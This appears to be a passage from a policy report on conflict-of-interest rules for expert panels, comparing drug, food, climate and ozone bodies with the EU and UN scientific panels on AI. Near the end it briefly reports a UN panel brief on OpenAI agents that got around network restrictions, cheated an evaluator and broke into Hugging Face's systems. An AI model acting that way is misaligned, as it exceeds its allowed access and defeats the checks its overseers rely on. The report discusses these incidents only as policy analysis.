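The WHO also handles opinions differently from EMA. In response to its public consultation, EMA refused to exclude experts for views they had expressed, because that would not respect freedom of speech. The WHO expects its advisers to have opinions, but it may treat leading an organization with a fixed public position as an interest to disclose and manage. On an AI panel, that could apply to both the head of an industry association that opposes licensing and the head of a campaign for a pause.

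The weak point in the WHO's process is that the unit organizing a meeting normally assesses the interests of the experts it wants to invite, and must consult the ethics office only in some cases. If the meeting is soon and the unit has no replacement for an expert, it has an obvious reason to call that expert's interest minor. The WHO limits the damage by aiming for a majority of experts with no declared conflict and a chair with none, and by publishing the names of proposed members so that the public has at least two weeks to report undeclared ties.

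### Panel members with industry ties at EFSA

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks in food. Its current rules, the *Decision of the Executive Director on Competing Interest Management* (2025), replaced a 2018 version and cover everyone from its management board to its working groups and outside contractors. EFSA can grant waivers in exceptional cases, but the longest-running argument is about the ordinary members it appoints to its panel on genetically modified organisms.

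The advocacy group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 11 of the EFSA panel's 19 members had conflicts of interest with industry in 2012–15, as did eight of 18 in 2015–18. After EFSA appointed a new panel in July 2024, another group, Testbiotech, found that almost half of the 16 members were involved in developing genetically engineered plants. Five had applied for patents on such plants, and the chair advised industry on EFSA's risk assessments. GMWatch's *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024) reported all of these figures and concluded that nothing had improved.

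The figures can't support that conclusion because they measure different things. The earlier counts covered conflicts with industry, while the 2024 count includes scientists who develop plants at a university and may receive no company money. The patents and the chair's advisory work are much more serious, since both could give someone a direct stake in how EFSA assesses risk.

EFSA told Le Monde that it would be "unrealistic" to rely on experts with no experience of how such plants are developed and used. That justifies hearing from plant developers, but not giving them nearly half the seats. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, suggested that EFSA copy IARC and take evidence from developers without letting them write or vote on the assessment. Testbiotech added that each seat given to a developer leaves less room for experts on other parts of the problem, such as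 ecologists. Similarly, an AI panel full of people who had trained large models could lack anyone who understood biological weapons or the power grid.

This dispute also shows why the number of waivers is a poor measure of a panel's independence. An agency can grant very few waivers and still have many panel members with industry ties if its definition of a conflict excludes those ties.

### Authors with conflicts at the IPCC

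The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can let an expert with a conflict of interest write the assessment itself. Its policy, adopted in 2011, normally excludes an author whose conflict cannot be resolved, but it allows an exception if the author would make a unique contribution and the IPCC can manage the conflict so that it does not harm the report. The bureau of the working group responsible for the report decides whether to grant the exception. If it does, it must publish the conflict and its reasons.

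Unlike the American waiver based on need, this test has two parts that an author must pass separately. Even an author with irreplaceable knowledge should stay out if nobody can contain the conflict.

Read literally, the word "unique" could exclude every qualified expert in a small field. Suppose only three people can explain how a new training method works, and all three own shares in the company that invented it. None of them is unique, so all three would be excluded, even though the panel needs one. An AI body that borrowed the rule should ask whether anyone without a conflict could make the same contribution.

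The IPCC can take more risk in appointing authors with industry ties because many other people check their work. Authors write in teams, outside experts and governments review the drafts, and the IPCC publishes the reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. A panel with a few weeks to review a new AI model would have far fewer chances to catch a biased passage.

### Industry engineers under the Montreal Protocol

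The Montreal Protocol goes furthest in using experts with industry ties. Governments agreed the treaty in 1987 to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, spray cans and factories. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and the panel's technical committees advise governments on which uses could end and how soon. The committees have included engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals, because these engineers knew whether a substitute would work.

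Committee members from industry serve as individuals, not as company representatives. They must declare their interests every year and step aside from particular pieces of work in which they have a conflict, such as a request that would specially benefit their employer. A job in the refrigeration industry doesn't disqualify someone from a committee on refrigeration. The committees advise governments, which make the decisions.

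Historians of the treaty often give the committees much of the credit for how quickly countries gave up CFCs. Electronics companies, for example, had used one CFC to clean circuit boards. Their engineers found that they could often clean the boards with water or other solvents, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. If a manufacturer called this impossible, an engineer from a rival that had already done it could challenge the claim, which an official without factory experience could hardly have done. Governments then had good reason to bring deadlines forward, and they moved from partial cuts to a full phase-out within a few years.

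Several conditions made this possible. The treaty had already committed governments to cuts, so the committees were mostly working out how to make them. Many members came from companies that bought CFCs rather than sold them, so they had no CFC profits to protect. Some chemical companies also wanted to sell the newer, more expensive replacements, and a ban on CFCs would create a market for them. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

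Where a condition was missing, progress was slower. Strawberry growers and other farmers used methyl bromide to kill soil pests, and many had no substitute they considered as cheap and effective. Rich countries were supposed to stop most uses by 2005, but some, including the United States, obtained exemptions for more than a decade afterwards. The replacement chemicals also caused problems. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. An engineer whose employer sells a substitute may be right that the old chemical can be phased out but still be a poor judge of what should replace it.

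The most important of these conditions don't hold for the central question in frontier AI oversight, whether a developer may train or release a particular model. Governments haven't agreed on a limit that would turn this into a question of method. A developer has no substitute to sell that would earn as much as the model it held back. Its rivals might welcome the delay, but they would gain by taking its customers, not by offering a safer way to do the same job.

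The model fits some narrower questions much better. Once a government has decided that developers must protect their AI models from theft, it needs to know which protections work and how soon companies could install them. Security engineers from several developers, cloud providers and chip makers could answer both questions, and some of their employers would be eager to sell the equipment. Members would still have to step aside when the committee compared their own company's product with a competitor's.

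The six bodies differ in who makes the decision and what the public sees, as well as in the role they allow:

| Body | Most that a conflicted expert may do | Who decides | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMA | Testify as an expert witness, then leave | EMA | Experts' declarations and CVs; restrictions in the minutes |
| IARC | Join discussions and draft text on exposure | IARC's secretariat | Names and interests, about two months ahead |
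| WHO | Take a full part if the interest is minor | Staff organizing the meeting | Relevant interests, in the meeting's report |
| EFSA | Serve under an exceptional waiver | EFSA | Experts' declarations |
| IPCC | Write part of the report | The working group's bureau | The conflict and the reasons for the exception |
| Montreal Protocol committees | Serve as a full member, with recusal from some work | The committees' leaders, with the member | Members' declarations |

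## Do disclosure, divestiture and balanced panels reduce bias?

All of the international bodies just described publish something about their experts' ties, and an FDA official reads out any waivers when a meeting opens. Disclosure is meant to help people allow for any bias a tie causes, but experiments suggest that it does this poorly and can even make advice worse. An agency can also ask the expert to sell the interest, balance her with someone who leans the other way, or change how the panel votes. Each of these works for only some ties.

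### Advisers who disclose a conflict

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of coins in a jar. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full design. Each of the 147 students was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion.

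Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but the other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, the estimator saw a line in bold type under the adviser's suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
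| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the suggestion than those who didn't, which was too little to offset the increase. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) gives two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers expect the listener to discount their advice, so they raise the figure to compensate. They also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

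The coin experiment is flawed because most people underestimated how much the jars held. An inflated suggestion could therefore be closer to the truth, and discounting it, though sensible, could make an estimate less accurate. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied so much that the typical error grew.

A second experiment avoided most of this problem by asking 261 people about the prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which they could judge fairly well. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose their pay and $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) lists a direct replication of this work among the experiments in which disclosure made advice worse.

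### When disclosure helps

The effect of disclosure depends on whether advisers can refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked people to estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. Advisers knew the right number, so any wrong number they gave was knowingly wrong. When they could not avoid the conflict, they overstated the number by an average of 29 dots without disclosure and 92 with it. In the next experiment, advisers could choose how they were paid. Without disclosure, 63% chose the scheme that rewarded misleading advice. With disclosure, 33% did, and the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8.

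An AI oversight body could get this benefit by announcing well in advance that it will publish its members' ties. A professor who hopes to serve might then turn down a developer's consulting contract. The announcement would do much less about shares an expert already holds or a job she has already had.

Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good past advice had been, or could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to catch. In one by Koch and Schmidt, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and listeners could often see afterwards that the advice had fallen outside it. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is sound. A panel member's claim that a model's safeguards are adequate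 is much harder to refute, and she may sincerely believe it.

Reputation can also keep advisers honest without disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), clients could choose advisers by their record, and the advisers showed little bias. When the experimenters introduced disclosure, the advisers began to slant their advice in ways clients found hard to detect.

Professional norms may explain some of these differences. Sah found that disclosure improved advice in settings where people expect advisers to put clients first, and worsened it where people expect them to act in their own interest. Doctors have a strong norm of putting clients first. Engineers who move between AI companies and public panels don't obviously have one yet, so an oversight body would have to make its expectations clear.

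### From a pair of students to a panel of experts

Disclosure should be safer on a panel than in these experiments. The estimators knew very little and heard from one person. Panel members can read the evidence themselves, and some may know enough to recognize a slanted claim. If the panel publishes a transcript, they also have to defend their statements to others in their profession.

But experts may ignore disclosures too. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial of 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at an emergency medicine journal, in which only some reviewers saw the authors' conflict statements. According to UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), reviewers did not take the statements into account in their recommendations, probably because they had no clear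 guidelines for using them. An agency that reads out a member's shareholdings and then moves on could easily get the same result. It would do better to ask a colleague without ties to check the technical claims behind that member's view.

Disclosure can also pressure listeners to follow the adviser's recommendation. Sah describes an experiment in which a man offered ferry passengers $5 for completing a survey, or a lottery ticket worth less on average. Only 8% took the ticket when he made no recommendation, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, even though they trusted him less. They didn't want to cost him the bonus or imply that he was biased. Panel members who will work together for years have more reason than ferry passengers to avoid offending each other in this way.

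People feel less pressure to follow an adviser's recommendation when someone else discloses the adviser's conflict. In another of Sah's experiments, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 52% when a third party did. The FDA's practice of having an official read the disclosure statement is therefore better than asking panel members to explain their own ties.

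Listeners may treat a disclosure as a credential. Sah and her colleagues showed about 450 men a film of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When he said he was biased toward surgery because he was a surgeon, 74% of the men chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't say so. An AI panel could similarly give more weight to an expert who discloses having trained the models under review.

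Disclosure is most useful to someone who can act on it. In a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, patients received a letter about their doctors' financial ties to industry before an appointment. Most learned about the ties, but their trust and attendance hardly changed. Sah suggests that it's hard to look for another doctor when you are ill. An agency, by contrast, can replace a panel member or discount her vote. Disclosure can cover any tie an expert is willing to declare, including a past job or a public opinion, but it leaves the tie in place.

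### Selling the interest

Divestiture ends an expert's financial stake, so nobody has to guess how much the stake affects her judgment. She sells the shares and reinvests the money in something the panel's decisions will hardly affect, such as a broad index fund. She should do this before she sees any confidential test results, because otherwise she could profit from knowing them.

Tax can make divestiture expensive. An official who sold shares for $1.1 million after buying them for $100,000 would owe $238,000 on the gain at the top US federal rate of 23.8%. Section 1043 of the US tax code lets her postpone that bill if she obtains a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale. She then has 60 days to put the proceeds into US government bonds or an approved diversified fund. For tax purposes, the new investment is treated as having the old purchase price,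 so she owes the postponed tax when she sells it.

However, the law excludes special government employees, a category that includes most members of FDA advisory committees. A part-time AI adviser with the same shares would have to pay the whole $238,000 in tax to attend a few meetings a year. Congress could fix this by extending the certificate to committee members, which would probably be better for the public than losing a rare expert.

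An expert who holds shares in a private company may be unable to sell them when the agency needs her to. Private developers can restrict who may buy their shares, and staff may have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. The company under review would then control when its reviewer could end her conflict. A blind trust doesn't solve the problem, because she knows what she put into it and remains conflicted until the trustee sells the shares.

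Unvested shares are even harder to divest. An employee receives them only if she stays for a set period, so she has nothing to sell yet. She can give them up, but she would lose their entire value, and a tax deferral wouldn't help. An agency will usually have to recuse someone with a large unvested or unsellable stake.

An expert who sells all her shares may still hope for a job with a company she reviews. US law treats negotiations with a future employer as a financial conflict, but it doesn't cover a vague expectation of an offer from a developer next year. Banning experts from working for the reviewed companies for a year or two after serving would address this problem more directly, though it would also discourage some people from joining. Selling shares also doesn't end an expert's friendships with former colleagues.

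Most of the case for divestiture rests on this kind of reasoning. Graham et al. (2025) call for more evaluation of conflict-of-interest policies other than disclosure, and no study seems to have compared how experts vote before and after they divest.

### Can opposite biases cancel out?

An agency that can't remove a bias might try to offset it with another. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, worked out mathematically when this should help. In their model, two experts who know the truth advise a decision-maker who doesn't. Each expert wants a decision somewhat higher or lower than the right one, and everyone knows the direction and size of each expert's bias. The experts speak in turn, as they also do in the published version (2001).

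A small example shows why a second expert can help. Suppose an agency must decide how long to delay a model for more testing. The right delay is zero, four or eight months, each equally likely. Expert A always wants a delay 3.5 months shorter than the right one. If the agency followed his advice, he would say zero when the right delay was four months, and four when it was eight. His advice is therefore worthless on its own, and the agency does best by always choosing four months, with an average error of about 2.7 months.

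Now add Expert B, who wants a delay 3.5 months longer than the right one and speaks after A. The agency responds in one of three ways:

- If A says that no delay is needed and B agrees, it orders none.
- If A says that no delay is needed and B objects, it concludes that the need is greatest and orders eight months.
- If A admits that some delay is needed, it orders six months, halfway between the two remaining possibilities.

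When no delay is needed, B would like 3.5 months, but she accepts zero because eight is even further from what she wants. When four or eight months are needed, she will object if A says zero, and the agency will then order eight. A therefore prefers to admit that a delay is needed and settle for six. The agency still can't tell four from eight, but its average error falls by half, to about 1.3 months.

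If B shared A's bias, she would not object when he said zero and the answer was four. The agency could no longer trust "no delay" and would go back to choosing four months every time. Krishna and Morgan show more generally that, in their model, a second expert with the same kind of bias adds nothing to what the less biased one would say alone, while experts with opposite biases help unless both are extreme. In the example, if B wanted more than four extra months, she would object to "no delay" even when it was right, so the agency would learn nothing from her objection. A panel that balances a company lobbyist against someone who wants to ban all new models could therefore be useless.

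The model assumes that the experts know the truth and that the agency knows their biases. Neither is quite true of a real panel, but the second assumption shows why disclosure is useful, since an agency can't set one bias against another if it doesn't know which way each expert leans.

Ties to different AI developers often look more opposed than they are. It depends on the question before the panel:

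| Question | Interest of someone tied to the developer under review | Interest of someone tied to a rival | Opposed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should one model's release wait? | Avoid the delay | Win customers during the delay | Usually |
| Is a test that every developer relies on inadequate? | Keep the test | Keep the test | No |
| Should all developers pay for outside testing? | Avoid the cost | Avoid the cost | Mostly no |
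| Where should a threshold for stricter rules fall? | Stay below it | Stay below it, or see the first developer caught | Sometimes |

On a panel reviewing an OpenAI model, shareholders in Google, Anthropic and Meta would therefore not balance one another. A general rule is more likely to unite the industry, although a large developer might welcome a requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford. To offset a shared bias, the agency would need someone from outside the industry, such as an insurer who would have to pay for accidents or a researcher who has argued for stricter rules. Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among members with ties to both sides, but this concerns competing interests within one person, so it doesn't settle whether members with opposing interests would balance one another.

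Balancing a panel can address loyalties and opinions, which experts can't divest, but not a bias that the agency doesn't know about or that all qualified experts share.

Changing a panel's membership doesn't reliably improve its advice either. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used transcripts and votes from FDA meetings between 2007 and 2020 to estimate how often each of 15 committees would make the right recommendation. Seven did so more than 80% of the time and four less than half the time. Those four did poorly almost entirely because of their members' preferences about which mistakes were worse to make, rather than because of bad information. Simulations that replaced members with government scientists or people from top research institutions had mixed results. Cutting discussion time generally made recommendations much worse. All these results are estimates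 from a statistical model.

### Voting at the same time

FDA committee members used to vote one after another, explaining their reasons as they went. On August 1, 2007, they began voting simultaneously, usually with electronic buttons, and revealing and explaining their votes afterwards. The agency worried that "momentum" from the early votes might sway later voters, perhaps subconsciously, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* (2007).

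*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from before and after the switch. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjusting for differences between the meetings, the fall was smaller but still large, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

More than half of the fall seems to have come from changes in the discussion before the vote, rather than from less copying during it. The discussion covered a wider range of subjects, as measured by the spread of meanings among the words in the transcripts. Members shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions that they addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Members have more reason to ask a specialist what she thinks if they can't see her vote before casting their own.

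The panels' advice may have improved as well. Among recommended drugs that reached the market without a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest safety warning, 14 out of 43 (33%) later received one under the old system, compared with six out of 68 (9%) under the new one. Withdrawals fell from 8.6% to 3.4% of recommended drugs, but only 11 drugs were withdrawn in total, too few to support a firm conclusion. The panels recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

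Every committee switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its limits on conflicted members in the same years. The effect on unanimous votes remained when the researchers controlled for the value of members' conflicts and looked only at the three years on either side of the change. They also found that discussions were more varied when members had larger conflicts, perhaps because the FDA had kept those members for their unusual knowledge.

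Simultaneous voting takes almost no effort, and it works even when nobody knows who has an industry tie. It stops a conflicted member from swaying her colleagues by voting first. Her own vote can still be biased, and so can her comments in the discussion. Biased comments are also the main danger in giving her a non-voting role. Panels that write consensus reports don't vote, but they could get some of the same protection by having members submit their conclusions simultaneously before negotiating the text.

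## What conflict rules do AI oversight bodies have now?

The European Union and the United Nations both appointed scientific panels on AI in 2026. The EU panel doesn't accept people who work for AI companies, while the UN panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### Who can join the EU panel

The EU panel's 60 members advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission announced their appointment on June 1, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can respond by demanding documents, testing the model or classifying it as a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties on risk assessment, incident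 reporting and cybersecurity. These responses can be expensive for the developer. A third of the members can also ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer, though the office may refuse.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sets out the main condition of independence. Members can't be employed by or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models when they apply or during their two-year term.

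Taken literally, this condition would exclude almost everyone. A professor who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The AI Act also counts a public body as a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so the whole staff of a university that built a tutoring system for its students could be ineligible. Most of the members work in academia, so the Commission evidently reads the condition more narrowly, but it didn't explain how in the call.

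The uncertainty matters most for people who test frontier models, because they usually need a developer's agreement to do so. The members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. Presumably the Commission doesn't treat an organization's agreement with a developer as a contract with each of its employees. That is sensible, since doing so would exclude the few hundred people who evaluate frontier models full-time. But under that reading, the condition doesn't cover a tie that could greatly affect an evaluator's career.

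Past employment at an AI developer doesn't disqualify members either. At least three used to work for a frontier developer: Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. The EU's drug agency, EMA, is much stricter. It bars a company's former employees from working on that company's products for three years. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, so under EMA's rule he couldn't work on OpenAI's models until October 2027, about 16 months into his 24-month term, although he could work on other developers' models. Under the US impartiality rule, which covers jobs held in the past year, he would have been free to work on OpenAI's models before the panel existed.

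The most surprising gap is that the call's automatic bar mentions only employment and contracts, not shares, whereas EMA allows no work at all by someone who owns shares in a drug company. Applicants must declare an investment in a company if it is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the votes, and the Commission then decides whether it is a conflict. Because the threshold applies to each company separately, someone with €9,000 in each of five developers could leave all five off that part of the form, despite holding €45,000 in the industry. A limit on the combined value, like the one in the US rules, would prevent this.

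### What EU members declare and what happens next

The rest of the EU's declaration form covers jobs, consulting and advisory board seats over the past five years, and research support to the applicant's institution. That support includes "non-monetary support", which should cover free computing and model access. Applicants must also list patents, expert testimony and any role in which they defended an opinion on AI. The family section covers parents, children, spouses and registered partners, but not other unmarried partners. If such a partner worked at Anthropic, the applicant would have to mention it only under a final catch-all question about anything else that might undermine independence.

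The European Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies for anyone to download, but takes steps to keep individual forms out of search engine results. Its staff may also check applicants' claims against public sources such as their publications, which the FDA doesn't do for its advisers.

A declared interest doesn't automatically count as a conflict. Commission staff must decide whether it could compromise the person's independence or could reasonably appear to. If so, they can either refuse to appoint the person or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, not helping to draft an opinion, or abstaining from discussion or voting on an item. The call's only guidance on this choice is that it depends on "the specific circumstances". It has no threshold for shareholdings and no rule on whether rare knowledge can count in a member's favor.

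*Article 68* of the AI Act requires the AI Office to set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts, so the members' declarations are meant to start that process. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence and disclosure, according to the copy of the implementing regulation on Springlex (2025).

This panel has 60 members, so it should be able to handle recusals more easily than an FDA committee of 13. The secretariat, with the chair's advice, chooses a member to lead each piece of work and can usually find one with no tie to the company concerned. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants it didn't appoint. With both the panel and the list to draw on, it could rarely claim that nobody else was available.

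Nationality may restrict the Commission's choice more than conflicts of interest do. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. According to the Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members meet this requirement, one more than the minimum. If two German members resigned and the two best replacements were American, the Commission could appoint only one of them. Many of the people who know frontier models best are American or British, so the rule further shrinks an already small pool of experts.

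The panel soon needed such people. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that help improve themselves. An evaluator who had investigated one of these incidents would know things that few academics could. But she might also be defending her own organization's findings, and might have needed a developer's permission to investigate.

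The rules allow a reasonable solution in which she could explain the evidence while a colleague who took no part in the investigation led the drafting. IARC does much the same when a working group assesses a member's own study. The panel can also hold public-interest hearings on a theme with outside witnesses, and it must publish the conclusions. A developer's engineer could answer questions there without joining the panel, a role similar to that of EMA's expert witnesses.

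The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel's members had held only two regular meetings by November 23, when they first met in person. The restrictions have therefore had little time to be tested in a dispute over a particular model.

### The case for strict exclusion

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argued before the panel existed that restrictions like these couldn't work. Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan wrote in ICCL's letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. They thought that so much money in the field would make it impossible to "actively manage" conflicts. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency,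 who holds that a conflict of interest must be eliminated.

Six months earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had annulled the decision on Hopveus because an expert two steps removed from it had a conflict of interest. ICCL also warned that AI companies would win similar cases if the panel wasn't objectively impartial. Suppose the panel votes 40 to 20 for an alert about a model, and the Commission then classifies the model as a systemic risk. If one of the 40 turns out to own shares in a rival, the developer can challenge the decision even though the other 39 votes would have been enough.

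The letter is less convincing on how easy strict exclusion would be. ICCL quotes a US antitrust official who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", then tells the Commission that finding an impartial panel won't be difficult. These claims can both be true only if neutral experts are rare worldwide but common among the academics whom the EU and its members fund. ICCL doesn't say how many neutral experts there are, and the number depends on which ties it would exclude. The highest figures in the Grey Hoodie study, which the letter cites, counted even old internships.

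The Commission appointed 60 people to the panel under a rule that bars current employees of AI companies, so ICCL was right that it could fill the panel without them. ICCL suggested that if the Commission ran out of experts without conflicts, it could put experts with conflicts on the Advisory Forum, a separate body that the AI Act created to hear from interested groups. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the Forum has 174 members, including some from industry. The Forum discusses matters such as technical standards and can't issue alerts about models.

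The best reply to ICCL is that a panel loses much more of an expert's help by excluding her entirely than by excluding her from one decision. A former OpenAI researcher who sits out a review of OpenAI's model can still help with the next five reviews of other companies' models. If the Commission never appoints her, the panel loses her help with all six. The Hopveus ruling doesn't require the Commission to keep her off the panel, because the company's complaint was that an expert had worked on a rival product and then helped judge the company's own. Excluding him from that review would have resolved the complaint.

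The reply fails for someone tied to most of the industry. An evaluator whose income depended on four of the five main developers would have to recuse themselves from nearly everything. ICCL's suggestion of a seat on the Forum, or an invitation to a hearing, makes more sense for that person than membership with a long list of restrictions.

### The UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel writes an annual report and shorter briefs, but it can't make binding recommendations. Its members began their three-year terms in February 2026. They elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel, and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

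The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep doing so afterwards. But the resolution doesn't name anyone to review the disclosures, require their publication or explain when a member should step aside. It bars UN employees from membership, but not employees of AI companies.

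The resolution also invites companies and foundations to help pay for the panel's work, and those contributions must be public. If a developer paid for the panel's travel, the payment would have to be public, but if it paid a member's salary, the resolution would require disclosure only to the UN.

The duty to disclose became firmer during the negotiations, but its wording became narrower. One United Nations (2025) draft encouraged, but did not require, candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts". The next United Nations (2025) draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped the phrase about potential and perceived conflicts. The final text still refers to interests that "may affect" impartiality, so a cautious member would probably declare the same things under either version, but a member who wanted to leave something out could justify it more easily under the final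 one. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) avoids this problem by defining potential conflicts and requiring members to disclose them.

The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel gives two reasons to trust its independence: members disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. The second means that a member who works at Google doesn't speak for Google, but Google can still pay, promote or dismiss her. Experiments on disclosure give little reason to think that declaring the job removes its influence.

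The short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show how common company ties are:

| Tie in the member's biography | Members | Organizations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works for a large company that builds AI | 5 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank |
| Founder, partner or executive of a smaller technology firm | 5 | Multiverse Computing, Ghamut, CoastGIS, Lelapa AI, MIM Solutions |
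| Founded a large company's cloud business | 1 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Leads a large language model project at a national AI program | 1 | AI Singapore |
| None of these | 28 | |

The five people in the first row couldn't serve on the EU panel, and some of those in the second probably couldn't either. The table's counts are minimums, because these biographies are only a few lines long and the table leaves out shares, consulting and research grants.

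Including company employees is easier to defend on this panel than it would be on the EU's, because the UN panel summarizes published research for governments and doesn't help enforce rules against developers. Thirty-five of its members don't work for a large AI company, and those who do can correct colleagues who misunderstand how the industry works. The climate panel also lets some authors with conflicts contribute, but it publishes its reasons for each exception.

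António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Few of the applicants may have had experience with frontier AI, and the UN also had to balance regions, sexes and disciplines. But with about 65 applicants for each seat, the UN should be able to explain why it needed a particular company's employee.

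### When the panel examined OpenAI

A general report on AI affects every company in roughly the same way, but in September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced something closer to a review of one company. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examined how OpenAI's agents had got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems between May and July. It used both companies' disclosures and METR's investigation. It made no recommendations, but presented the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings of how people could lose control of AI.

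None of the 40 biographies mentions a job at OpenAI, but Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it, and Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders. A rival's employee might gain if the brief made OpenAI look careless, while a Microsoft employee might prefer a gentler account. All of them might want to blame the technology rather than the company, since their own employers could later have the same problem. The founding resolution doesn't settle whether any of them should have left the drafting to others. An FDA committee reviewing one company's product would have had to consider that question for each member.

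Four days after the date on the brief, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A tie to a developer's donor is weaker than a job at the developer, but it still belongs in a public declaration because readers may reasonably want to know whether several members depend on the same few donors. If the UN had published the declarations in February, journalists could have examined these ties before the panel judged anyone.

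Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to both the panel's "structural opacity" and the brief itself. They thought the brief treated OpenAI's poor security and oversight as a technical mystery about the model's goals, when ordinary corporate liability was a better answer. The brief does discuss liability, and it attributes agents' behavior to companies' choices about training and access. Even if the critics are right about its emphasis, members' company ties are only one possible explanation. Bengio has warned about loss of control for years without working for a developer, and other members may share his view. As with the FDA's voting records, an outsider can't tell from the conclusion alone whether it came from a financial tie or a sincere belief.

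Governments had raised doubts about the panel earlier. When it was appointed, Ukraine expressed concern about a possible conflict of interest involving the expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's only Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank. The United States objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Neither government had a neutral motive, since Ukraine is at war with Russia and the Trump administration opposes giving international bodies authority over AI. A published procedure would have given the UN a better answer to both governments than Guterres's assurance that the panel was "fully independent", quoted in IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*.

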